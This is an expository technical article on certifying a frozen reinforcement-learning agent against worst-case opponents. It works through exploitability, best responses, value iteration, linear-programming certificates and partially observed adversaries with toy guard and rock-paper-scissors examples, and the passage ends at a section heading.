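# Certifying a fixed trained agent against adversaries: best responses and exploitability

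## What is being certified: a frozen agent, its worst opponent and the loss between them

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, for example in a board game or a hand of poker. After training stops, its behaviour no longer changes. Its developers may then want to know how badly an opponent could beat it, including opponents that nobody has built yet. A certificate is a checkable proof that no adversary in a stated class gains more than a stated amount. The adversary may be a person, a rival program or a hostile environment, such as traffic that hinders the agent as much as the rules allow.

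Testing alone does not produce such a proof. If testers try a hundred opponents and the best of them wins 3% of its games, then 3% is a lower bound on what the strongest adversary can achieve. A certificate needs an upper bound, a figure that provably no adversary can exceed.

### The game and its two players

The standard setting is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. If play moves through a series of situations, the game is called a stochastic game or Markov game. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the usual components: a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, a payoff at each step, and a fixed number of steps. A policy (or strategy) gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here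 $\pi$ is the fixed agent's policy, $\mu$ is the adversary's policy, and $u(\pi,\mu)$ is the adversary's average gain when the two play each other.

When a single decision-maker faces chance, the same model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Freezing the agent leaves the adversary facing an MDP, because the agent's moves become one more source of chance.

Often a player does not see the whole state. A poker player knows her own cards and the betting so far, but not her opponents' cards. Game theorists group the situations a player cannot tell apart into an information set, and her policy must treat them alike. They usually also assume perfect recall, meaning she never forgets what she has seen or done. The one-player version of this setting is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

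Three quantities carry the rest of the subject:

$$B(\pi)=\max_{\mu}\,u(\pi,\mu),\qquad v=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\,u(\pi',\mu),\qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi)=B(\pi)-v.$$

A policy $\mu$ that reaches the maximum in the first formula is a best response to the agent, and $B(\pi)$ is the best-response value. The game value $v$ is what the adversary gains on average when both sides play optimally. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference in these games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses this result to identify the worst-case optimum with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Exploitability is never negative and is zero for an optimal agent. All three quantities are averages over many plays, so a bound on $B(\pi)$ does not limit the adversary's gain in any single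 play.

In rock-paper-scissors, we can find an agent's worst opponent by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, and the agent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An adversary that always throws paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages $\tfrac12-\tfrac14=0.25$ per round. Always throwing rock averages $\tfrac14-\tfrac14=0$, and always throwing scissors averages $\tfrac14-\tfrac12=-0.25$. Any mixture of throws scores a weighted average of these numbers, so no adversary can do better than 0.25.

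That is already a certificate, because the three sums cover infinitely many adversary policies and anyone can check them. The game value is 0, since a player who throws each shape a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, so the agent's exploitability is also 0.25. The best response here involves no randomness, because an adversary that knows the agent's probabilities gains nothing by being unpredictable when the agent cannot react. The agent itself needs randomness, because if it always threw the same shape, it would lose every round to a best response.

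### One gap, an average or a sum

Most games treat the two players differently. White moves first in chess, and the two seats in heads-up poker have different obligations. An agent that plays both seats needs a policy for each. Researchers combine its losses into one number in several ways, and they disagree about which number to call exploitability.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the player in the second seat pays the player in the first seat a fee of 0.10 per round. Nothing about good play changes, but the game is now worth 0.10 to whoever sits first. The same agent, with the same frequencies in both seats, gives these figures:

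| Adversary's seat | Best-response value | Game value for the adversary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sum of both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of both | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The fee distorts the best-response value in each seat and drops out of the sum. This holds in general. Let $v$ now stand for the value of the game to the first seat, so that the second seat's value is $-v$, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the adversary's best-response values when it sits first and second. The gaps are $B_1-v$ and $B_2+v$, and adding them gives

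$$(B_1-v)+(B_2+v)=B_1+B_2.$$

The game value $v$ cancels, so we can grade an agent without knowing $v$ or solving the game. This matters because, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, finding the game value is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy.

The sum over players is called NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, defines it slightly differently. Each player's term is what that player would gain by switching from its current policy to a best response, so the baseline is the result of the current pair of policies rather than the game value. In a zero-sum game, the current results and the game values each sum to zero across players, so the total is the same even where the individual terms differ. If the payoffs sum to some other constant, that constant must be subtracted first.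 Otherwise, in chess scored as 1, ½ and 0, a perfect pair of policies would have an "exploitability" of one half.

*OpenSpiel* then divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues also use the average in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). But *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) call the undivided sum exploitability. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues use the term for both the gap in one seat and the average over two in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. The rock-loving agent's exploitability is therefore 0.25 under some papers' definitions and 0.50 under others.

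Papers still measure exploitability in different ways, which is a nuisance more than a dispute. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces earlier results, had to convert them to a common measure, and *RSD-Poker* (2026) still has to specify that its exploitability is half of NashConv. From here on, exploitability means the gap to the game value, averaged over both seats if an agent plays both.

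$v$ cancels only if the agent plays both seats. A program that only defends has a policy for one side of the game, so there is no second gap to add, and $v$ stays in the formula.

### An acceptable loss and an optimal agent

For some purposes $v$ does not matter. Suppose a customer requires that no adversary succeed in more than 5% of its attempts. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, $B(\pi)$ is the highest success rate that any adversary can reach. The requirement is then $B(\pi)\le 0.05$, which does not depend on how well another agent might have done.

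Measuring how far an agent is from optimal does require the game value, and it can lead to a different verdict than the adversary's win rate. Suppose rock-paper-scissors is scored by the adversary's wins alone, with ties counted as failures for the adversary. The adversary wins half its rounds against the rock-loving agent and a third against the best possible agent. The rock-loving agent's exploitability is therefore only one sixth, but no agent could pass a test that limits the adversary to winning 5% of rounds.

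Rudolph and colleagues computed a more extreme case in Dark Hex, a version of Hex in which neither player sees the other's stones. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. On a 3-by-3 board under the classical rules, the game value is 1.0 for the first player, who wins every time with optimal play. A program that plays the second seat perfectly therefore has zero exploitability but loses every game to a best response. Conversely, an agent that concedes 4% passes the customer's test comfortably, even if a better one would have conceded only 0.1%.

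An upper bound on $B(\pi)$ is enough to answer the 5% question. Showing that an agent is nearly optimal without computing $v$ exactly also requires a lower bound on $v$. To prove that bound, one needs an adversary policy that guarantees at least that gain against every possible agent.

### Why a winning record settles neither question

Developers more often report match results, or a rating computed from them. The best-known rating is Elo, which gives each player a number $r$ and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

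$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If rock, paper and scissors are entered as three players, they all receive the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

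Researchers differ on how common such circles are. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) finds them in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II but describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive, while *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points to violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. Where circles exist, an agent's rating also depends on which opponents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that the rating rises if someone enters many copies of an opponent the agent beats, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that long-run ratings then depend on how often each pair of players meets.

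Still, circles are probably a lesser problem than missing opponents. Even a tournament whose results contained no circles would include only the opponents who entered. The best-response value is a maximum over all adversaries, while the worst result in a pool is a maximum over a few of them, so a pool can only give a lower bound on that value.

An agent can do well on average and still lose badly to one opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a pool of 43 programs from two old programming competitions. A match consists of 1,000 throws, and a program may study its opponent as the match goes on. PHASENBOTT won an average of 232 points per match against the pool, among the best records there, but lost 112 points per match to its worst opponent in the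 pool. An agent that throws at random averaged zero and had almost nothing to exploit. (Its measured worst loss was about 9 points, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute to noise and predictable random-number generators.) GREENBERG, the strongest entrant, did well on both measures, averaging 288 points and losing fewer than 4 to its worst opponent in the pool. The averages alone would not have shown how much more PHASENBOTT lost to its worst opponent than GREENBERG did.

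Lanctot and colleagues then trained eight new adversaries against each program separately. The worst loss, averaged over the programs, rose from 316 points within the pool to 420 against the trained adversaries. The pool of 43 had therefore missed a good part of the loss an adversary could cause, and the true worst loss may be higher than 420, since that figure comes from only eight attempts per program.

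The same split appears in poker. PULPO won the bankroll event of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, which rewards total winnings, but a best response would win 399 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h) against it.

The gap between an agent's loss to a near-optimal opponent and its loss to its worst opponent varies from game to game. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, and played it against a near-optimal policy. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, the agent lost 0.72 per game. They compare this with its NashConv of 4.78, but NashConv sums over both seats, so the comparable figure is 2.39, a bit more than three times the match result. In Liar's Dice, the same conversion gives a worst-case loss of 0.79, fairly close to the match result of 0.655. A near-optimal policy is not designed to exploit a particular agent's mistakes,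 and whether it gains from them depends on the game.

Worst-case performance does not measure general ability. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Their exploitability is identical, but nobody would call them equally good at chess. A match record is more useful for choosing a sparring partner, though it is the wrong evidence for a claim about every possible opponent.

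### What "fixed" excludes

All the definitions above take $\pi$ to be one unchanging rule. The rule may involve chance, and it may use memory within a match, since the history counts as part of the situation. The rock-paper-scissors programs adapt to their opponents for 1,000 throws and still count as fixed if they start each match afresh, because the same history then always leads to the same probabilities. The definitions exclude an agent that carries something over from one match to the next, or that its developers update after the test.

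An agent that throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation plays each a third of the time in the long run. An analyst who treated the rounds as separate games with those frequencies would wrongly report an exploitability of zero, because an opponent who remembers the last round can win every round after the first.

The problem is subtler for programs that compute their moves during play. Schmid describes a program that runs a solver a little longer before each decision and then acts on the solver's latest optimal policy. Each decision agrees with some optimal policy, but different decisions may agree with different ones, and the combination can lose heavily. To find the worst case for a program with such memory, one has to treat the whole sequence of matches as a single game, whose size grows exponentially with the number of matches. If the program's move probabilities in a given situation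 never depend on earlier matches, one can instead query them in every situation and record them in a table.

*NashDreamer* (2026) evaluates a neural network in this way. The procedure queries the trained network at every information set of the game, rules out illegal moves and records the probabilities in a table. It then computes each player's best response to that table, using the real game rather than the network's learned model of it. The result applies only to that table. Further training may change the network's probabilities anywhere in the game, so the calculation has to be repeated.

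## Fixing the agent leaves the adversary an ordinary planning problem

Finding the worst-case opponent for a fixed agent means solving the adversary's Markov decision process (MDP). This is usually much easier than solving a game, and checking the answer takes little computation.

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. The building starts in state L (low alert) and can move to state H (high alert). In L, the guard watches door 1 with probability 0.7 and door 2 with probability 0.3. In H, the guard watches each door with probability 0.5. The guard and an intruder choose at the same time. An intruder who tries the unwatched door gets in and wins. Trying the watched door raises the alert to H if the state is L, and ends in capture if it is H. In H, the intruder can also wait, which leads back to L with probability 0.8 and to capture with probability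 0.2. Getting in scores 1 and capture scores 0, so the best-response value is the highest probability of getting in that any intruder can achieve.

### Averaging over the agent's moves

The rules of the game give an outcome for each pair of choices, one by the guard and one by the intruder. But the intruder has to pick a door without knowing where the guard is, so only the average over the guard's choices matters to her. If she tries door 2 in L, the guard is at door 1 with probability 0.7 and she gets in. With probability 0.3 the guard is at door 2 and the alert rises. The same averaging for her other four options gives the whole planning problem:

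| State | Intruder's action | Gets in | Captured | Next state L | Next state H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Door 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| L | Door 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| H | Door 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| H | Door 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| H | Wait | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The guard no longer appears as a player. In general, let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the agent plays $a$ and the adversary plays $b$, and let $r(s,a,b)$ be the adversary's payoff for that step. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, give the formulas for the MDP that remains when one side's policy is fixed. In the notation used here they are

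$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad r_\pi(s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

In the guard example, $r_\pi(s,b)$ is simply the "gets in" column.

The adversary loses nothing from this averaging. Even if she finds out afterwards which door the guard was watching, this doesn't help her predict the guard's next choice, which depends only on whether the building is in L or H. Games in which the players take turns are simpler still, because each of the agent's turns becomes a chance event with fixed probabilities.

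The sum over $a$ can have many terms if the agent is several programs acting independently. Twenty guards who each choose between two posts have $2^{20}$ joint choices, a little over a million. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) compute an adversary's reply to a team in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*. They note that computing the averages could take time exponential in the number of players, and they assume access to a routine that simulates the adversary's environment efficiently.

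### An agent that remembers

The guard's probabilities depend only on the current state, but many agents also use memory, such as the rock-paper-scissors agent that throws the three shapes in strict rotation. These agents can be handled by counting their memory as part of the state. If an agent with memory $m$ plays $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s,m)$, and a known rule updates $m$ after each step, then the adversary faces an MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,m)$, and the averaging works as before. A game with 1,000 states and an agent with ten possible memory contents give 10,000 pairs. The rotating agent gives three pairs, one for each possible last throw.

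For this to work, the adversary must be able to see or reconstruct the agent's memory, which she can do whenever it is a record of public events. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) studies agents of this kind, which base each move on the last $k$ rounds of a repeated game. The states of the MDP are then all possible records of $k$ rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, so a round has four possible outcomes and the MDP has $4^k$ states, or 16 for a memory of two rounds and more than a million for ten.

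One of Wang and Lin's examples is an agent that forgives a single defection. It cooperates with probability 0.9, unless the other player has defected twice in a row, in which case the probability drops to 0.1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. (The game is not zero-sum, but the calculation only needs the responding player's payoffs.) Wang and Lin's solver finds that the best response is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. An opponent who alternates never defects twice in a row, so the agent keeps cooperating with probability 0.9. Against it, cooperating earns $0.9\times3=2.7$ on average and defecting earns $0.9\times5+0.1\times1=4.6$, so alternating averages 3.65 per round, compared with 2.7 for constant cooperation and 1.4 for constant defection. (Wang and Lin print 2.67 for the alternating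 policy, which doesn't fit the payoffs they state.) Maximizing the payoff of each round separately would lead to constant defection, the worst of the three policies.

The alternating policy is deterministic, which is typical. Wang and Lin prove that a deterministic best response always exists against agents with $k$ rounds of memory that give every action some positive probability. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, state a related fact for games with a fixed number of steps. If the agent's move depends only on the state and the step number, some best response also depends only on these, even when the adversary is allowed to remember the entire history. So the search can skip nearly all of the adversary's possible policies and still find a best response.

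The adversary must know which agent she faces. Wang and Lin also built a tournament in which one player had to use a single policy against ten opponents of two types. The best deterministic policy that looked back one round averaged 1.90, and a randomised one averaged 2.02.

### Solving the adversary's problem

Let $V(s)$ be the most that the adversary can gain on average from state $s$ onwards. Whatever she does first, she should continue as well as possible from wherever she ends up. This gives the Bellman equation:

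$$V(s)=\max_b\Big[r_\pi(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later payoffs count for less. In the guard example, later success counts in full, so $\gamma=1$. If the game lasts a fixed number of steps, the state includes the step number, and we compute $V$ backwards from the last step, after which it is zero.

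For the intruder the equation amounts to two lines:

$$V(L)=\max\{0.3+0.7\,V(H),\;\;0.7+0.3\,V(H)\},\qquad V(H)=\max\{0.5,\;\;0.8\,V(L)\}.$$

Suppose she tries door 2 in L and waits in H. Then $V(L)=0.7+0.3\times0.8\,V(L)$, so $V(L)=0.7/0.76\approx0.921$ and $V(H)=0.8\,V(L)\approx0.737$. No other action does better at these values. Door 1 in L would give about 0.816, and trying a door in H would give 0.5. The policy is therefore a best response, and the guard's best-response value is about 0.921.

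A tester might well leave out waiting, because it never wins by itself and carries a 20% risk of capture. An intruder who never waits tries door 2 in L, then either door in H if that fails, and gets in with probability $0.7+0.3\times0.5=0.85$.

The guard's result of 0.921 should be compared with that of a perfect guard, who still loses most of the time because the doors are hard to defend. If a guard watches each door half the time in both states, the intruder's best reply is to try either door in L and wait in H. This succeeds with probability $x=0.5+0.5\times0.8\,x$, so $x=5/6$. An intruder who picks a door at random in L and waits in H also succeeds with probability exactly 5/6 against any guard, because the door she picks is unwatched half the time. Neither side can guarantee a better result, so the game value is 5/6 and the original guard's exploitability is about $0.921-0.833=0.088$.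 If the tester had mistaken the intruder who never waits for a best response, the estimate would have been 0.017, about a fifth of the true value.

With two states we can guess the best policy and check it. For larger problems the standard method is value iteration, which puts a first guess for $V$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. If the first guess is zero everywhere, the guess after $n$ rounds is the best chance of getting in within $n$ moves. The guesses approach $V$ from below, but they don't show how far there is still to go. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, describe a variant called interval iteration, which runs a second copy starting from 1. For state L the two copies give:

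| Rounds | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| 6 | 0.917 | 0.922 |

After six rounds the true value lies in an interval about 0.005 wide. The second copy is worth running because a single run can still be far from the true value when its numbers hardly change. Asadi and Chatterjee recall that if one more round would change no value by more than $\varepsilon$, the error may still be as large as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.999$, values that move by 0.0001 per round could be off by 0.1.

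Linear programming gives the exact answer. It replaces each maximum in the Bellman equation by one inequality per action, and then looks for the smallest non-negative numbers that satisfy all of them:

$$\text{minimise }\sum_s U(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(s)\ge r_\pi(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)\,U(s')\ \text{ for all } s,b.$$

Since the agent's probabilities are now fixed, every constraint is linear in the unknowns $U(s)$. For the guard, the solution is $U(L)=35/38$ and $U(H)=14/19$, the same values as before.

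The program has one unknown per state and one inequality for each pair of a state and an action. Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, so the time needed to solve the adversary's problem is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities. The number of policies grows much faster. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, the adversary has $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies, but the linear program has only 10,000 inequalities. There is no need to check every policy because, with the Bellman equation, the best action in one state can be found without trying every combination of actions in the others.

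Linear programming isn't usually the fastest method in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues regard policy iteration as the most efficient exact method. It starts from some policy, computes its value, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If the intruder's starting policy is never to wait, waiting in H is worth $0.8\times0.85=0.68$, which is more than the 0.5 from not waiting, so the algorithm makes that one switch and stops.

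### Solving the whole game is harder

If we wanted to find the best possible guard instead of the worst intruder for this guard, the guard's probabilities would also be unknowns, and the constraints would multiply them by the unknown values $U(s')$. Kalogiannis and colleagues write out a program of this kind for a team facing an adversary. When the team's policy is left open, the set of solutions that meet the constraints is not convex, and the standard theory of linear programs does not apply. Once the team's policy is fixed, the program describes the adversary's MDP.

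The classic hard case is the simple stochastic game, in which two players and chance take turns moving a token from state to state, one player trying to reach a target and the other trying to prevent it. The standard reference is *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (Condon, 1992). *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) credits Condon with proving that deciding whether a game's value reaches a threshold $q$ is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The check takes a policy for each side, computes the resulting values from linear equations and tests them against the Bellman equations. No polynomial-time algorithm for finding these policies is known, and more than thirty years after Condon's paper, Asadi and Chatterjee still describe such an algorithm as a major open problem. MDPs do have a known polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved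 that one is impossible for simple stochastic games.

The guard example is a concurrent game rather than a simple stochastic game, because the guard and the intruder move at the same time. Asadi and Chatterjee report that in some concurrent games, any nearly optimal policy has to use probabilities so small that writing them out in full takes a number of digits exponential in the size of the game. They also prove that comparing a game's exact value with a threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. That number may have exponentially many digits, so computing it to check its sign isn't practical.

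All of this concerns games of unlimited length. If a game has a fixed number of steps, we can solve it for both players by working backward from the last step, and Bai and colleagues give methods that find nearly optimal policies for both sides in polynomial time. But the solution describes an ideal guard. To find out how much the actual guard can lose, we still have to compute a best response to it.

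### One policy for a lower bound, one function for an upper bound

Any adversary policy gives a lower bound on how often the agent can lose. To show that the guard can lose at least 85% of the time, it's enough to take the intruder who never waits and calculate how often she gets in. The bound holds however she was found, and even if a better intruder exists.

What proves an upper bound is a non-negative function $U$ on the states that satisfies the inequalities of the linear program. Take $U(L)=0.93$ and $U(H)=0.75$. There are five inequalities to check, one for each row of the intruder's table:

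| State and action | Right-hand side | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| L, door 1 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825 | 0.93 |
| L, door 2 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 | 0.93 |
| H, door 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| H, door 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| H, wait | 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744 | 0.75 |

Every right-hand side is below its bound, so no intruder can get in more than 93% of the time from L. To see why, let an intruder follow any plan whatever, possibly with dice and a perfect memory. Whichever action she takes first, the inequality for that action guarantees that $U(L)$ is at least her chance of getting in on that move plus the average of $U$ over the states she may reach next. The same holds for her second move from each of those states, and so on. After $n$ moves,

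$$U(L)\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{in within } n \text{ moves})+\text{average of } U \text{ where she then stands}.$$

$U$ counts as zero once she is inside or captured. The last term can't be negative, so we can drop it. The inequality then holds for every $n$, and therefore also for her chance of ever getting in. Checking five sums thus covers infinitely many intruders, as checking three sums did in rock-paper-scissors.

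The certificate also bounds exploitability. The intruder who picks a door at random in L and then waits in H gets 5/6 against every guard, so the game value is at least 5/6. This guard's exploitability is therefore at most $0.93-0.833$, or about 0.097.

Checking $U$ is easier than finding it. The checker goes through the states and actions once, and if $U$ passes, the bound holds, whether $U$ came from a linear program, interval iteration, or a guess. Asadi and Chatterjee use this in their result on concurrent games. Their short proofs of a game's approximate value consist of a policy for each player and upper and lower bounds on the values of the two MDPs obtained by fixing each policy in turn. The verifier confirms the bounds by applying the Bellman formula once for each state and action.

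If the numbers fail these inequalities, the bound may still be true. For example, $U(L)=0.93$ and $U(H)=0.80$ are both true upper bounds, but they fail the second inequality because $0.7+0.3\times0.80=0.94$, which is greater than $U(L)$.

Rounding causes the same problem. To three decimals the exact solution is 0.921 and 0.737, and that pair also fails, because $0.7+0.3\times0.737=0.9211$, which is slightly more than 0.921. Rounding both numbers up to 0.922 and 0.738 gives a pair that passes. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds to the nearest available number, usually makes certificates invalid. Rounding upwards in the run from above and downwards in the run from below produced significantly more valid ones. They added certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, and wrote a separate checker whose correctness they proved with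 a proof assistant. The checks exposed bugs in their code while they were writing it. Anyone who relies on a certificate then has to trust the small checker, but not the large program that produced the numbers.

Reversing the inequalities doesn't always give a certificate for lower bounds. Suppose the intruder may also loiter in L, at no risk and for as long as she likes. The claim that she gets in with certainty from L and with probability 0.8 from H then passes the reversed test, because some action in each state supports the claimed value. Loitering in L leads back to a state whose claimed value is 1, and waiting in H supports the 0.8. But loitering never gets her through a door, and her true best chance is still 0.921. Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such circular claims by adding a policy to the certificate, along with evidence that the policy makes progress towards the goal. The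 proof of the lower bound therefore also relies on an actual adversary. The upper bound still holds, because loitering only adds the inequality $U(L)\ge U(L)$.

Loitering does make an upper bound harder to find. Interval iteration from above would now stay at 1 in state L forever, since the same circular reasoning supports the starting guess. The method must first merge groups of states in which the adversary can circle indefinitely. The linear program still returns the right answer because it computes the smallest solution.

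### What the adversary's MDP takes for granted

The guard's certificate is a proof about the numbers in the table, which may differ from the real guard's behaviour. If someone estimated the 0.7 by watching the guard for a week, the true figure could be 0.75, and an adversary playing a best response would then get in with probability 0.9375, above the certified 0.93. A certificate with some slack tolerates small errors. With $U(L)=0.93$ and $U(H)=0.75$, the two inequalities for L hold as long as the guard watches door 1 with a probability between 0.28 and 0.72. The exact solution fails as a certificate if that probability is even slightly above 0.7. These errors are a serious concern for an agent that one can only observe from outside, but a minor one for a program whose probabilities can be read directly from its code or network.

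Learning a best response to an agent with an unknown policy can be hard even in a tiny game. Bai and colleagues construct one with two states and two actions per player, in which the agent's moves may depend on the whole history. Finding a nearly best response by playing against such an agent is as hard as "learning parity with noise", a cryptography problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. They point out that, in the worst case, learning the best response in this setting is harder than finding an equilibrium of the game, though it is usually easier.

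The transition model also has to be right. The inequality for waiting in H holds only if the chance of getting back to L is at most about 0.806. If the true chance were 0.85, the intruder could reach 0.94. The rules of poker and Go specify the transition model exactly, but for a robot or a car, somebody has to justify the model separately. An error in it is as damaging to the certificate as an error about the agent.

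The calculation also assumes a finite number of states, few enough for the computer to visit each one. Most games that people play have too many states to list, so the calculation is impractical for them even though its running time is polynomial in the number of states.

Finally, the certificate assumes that the adversary sees the state and the agent's memory, but not the agent's next move. It does not cover an intruder who can predict which door the guard is about to watch, say because a program chose the door using predictable random numbers. Such an intruder would get in every time. The upper bound still holds for an adversary who sees less than the state, because one who sees everything could ignore the extra information. But the bound may then be much too pessimistic, and solving this MDP no longer gives the true best response.

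## When the adversary sees only part of the situation

The intruder in the last example knew how likely the guard was to watch each door, and she could also see whether the building was on low or high alert. An adversary can also know an agent's strategy without seeing the full situation. For example, a poker player with a copy of her opponent's program might know exactly how often it bluffs with each hand, but not which cards it holds.

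Certification usually assumes that the adversary knows the agent's policy, so that the bound holds even against someone who has stolen the program. The rules of the game determine how much of the state she sees, and the maximum in $B(\pi)$ is taken only over the policies those rules allow her.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the intruder arrives to assign the guard permanently to door 1 or door 2. The intruder knows about the coin toss but not its result. She can try a door at any time, which gets her in if it is unwatched and gets her captured if it is watched. She can also look first. Each look gives her a signal that names the watched door correctly with probability 0.8. It also leads to capture with probability 0.1, regardless of the guard's position or the signal.

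An intruder who tries a door immediately wins half the time. If she looks once and then tries the door the signal did not name, she wins if she escapes capture and the signal is right, which has probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. It is less obvious whether a second look would be worth the risk.

### Beliefs take the place of states

The intruder faces a POMDP, because she receives signals but doesn't see the state. Her policy may depend on every signal so far, and the number of possible signal histories doubles with each look. Fortunately, all that matters about a history is how probable it makes each state. These probabilities together form a belief, written here as $\beta(s)$. If the adversary takes action $b$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

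$$\beta'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',b)\sum_s P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)\,\beta(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o\mid s'',b)\sum_s P_\pi(s''\mid s,b)\,\beta(s)}.$$

$P_\pi$ is the transition probability averaged over the agent's moves, as before, and $O(o\mid s',b)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $s'$. The numerator is the probability of reaching $s'$ and observing $o$, and the denominator is the total probability of observing $o$.

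The guard never moves, so the formula becomes much simpler. If $\beta$ is the probability that the guard is at door 1, a signal naming door 1 changes it to

$$\beta'=\frac{0.8\,\beta}{0.8\,\beta+0.2\,(1-\beta)}.$$

The first such signal raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to $16/17$, about 0.941. If the second signal names door 2 instead, the belief returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more signals name one door than the other, not on their order.

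Knowing the agent's policy helps the adversary infer what she can't see. Suppose a poker program holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=0.75$. An adversary who didn't know the two percentages couldn't calculate this.

With beliefs in place of states, the adversary has an ordinary MDP again, and its Bellman equation is

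$$V(\beta)=\max_b\Big[r_\pi(\beta,b)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid\beta,b)\,V(\beta_{b,o})\Big],$$

where $r_\pi(\beta,b)$ is the average payoff under the belief and $\beta_{b,o}$ is the belief after the update. For the intruder, the best results from trying a door and from looking are:

| Lead of one door in the signals | Belief that this door is watched | Try the other door | Look, then continue optimally |
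|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.783 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.941 | at most 0.9 |

The figure 0.783 is her chance of winning if she looks a second time. If she survives that look, the new signal agrees with the first with probability 0.68, which raises her chance of winning to 0.941. Otherwise she is back at the start, where her chance is 0.72. At a lead of two or more, trying a door wins with probability above 0.9, and looking again can't match that because it carries a 10% risk of capture. Her best response is therefore to look once and then try a door, so the best-response value is 0.72. An intruder who keeps looking until one door has a lead of two wins only about 70% of the time.

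The same numbers form a certificate like the one for the fully informed intruder, except that the function $U$ is now defined on beliefs. It equals 0.72 at the start, 0.8 at a lead of one, and the belief itself at any larger lead. The inequalities hold for both actions at every belief the intruder can reach, so no intruder wins more than 72% of the time, however often she looks.

Most POMDPs aren't this simple. Every combination of an action and an observation may lead to a new belief, so an adversary with three actions and two possible observations per step can have $6^{10}$ (about 60 million) histories after ten steps.

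### Giving the adversary more information

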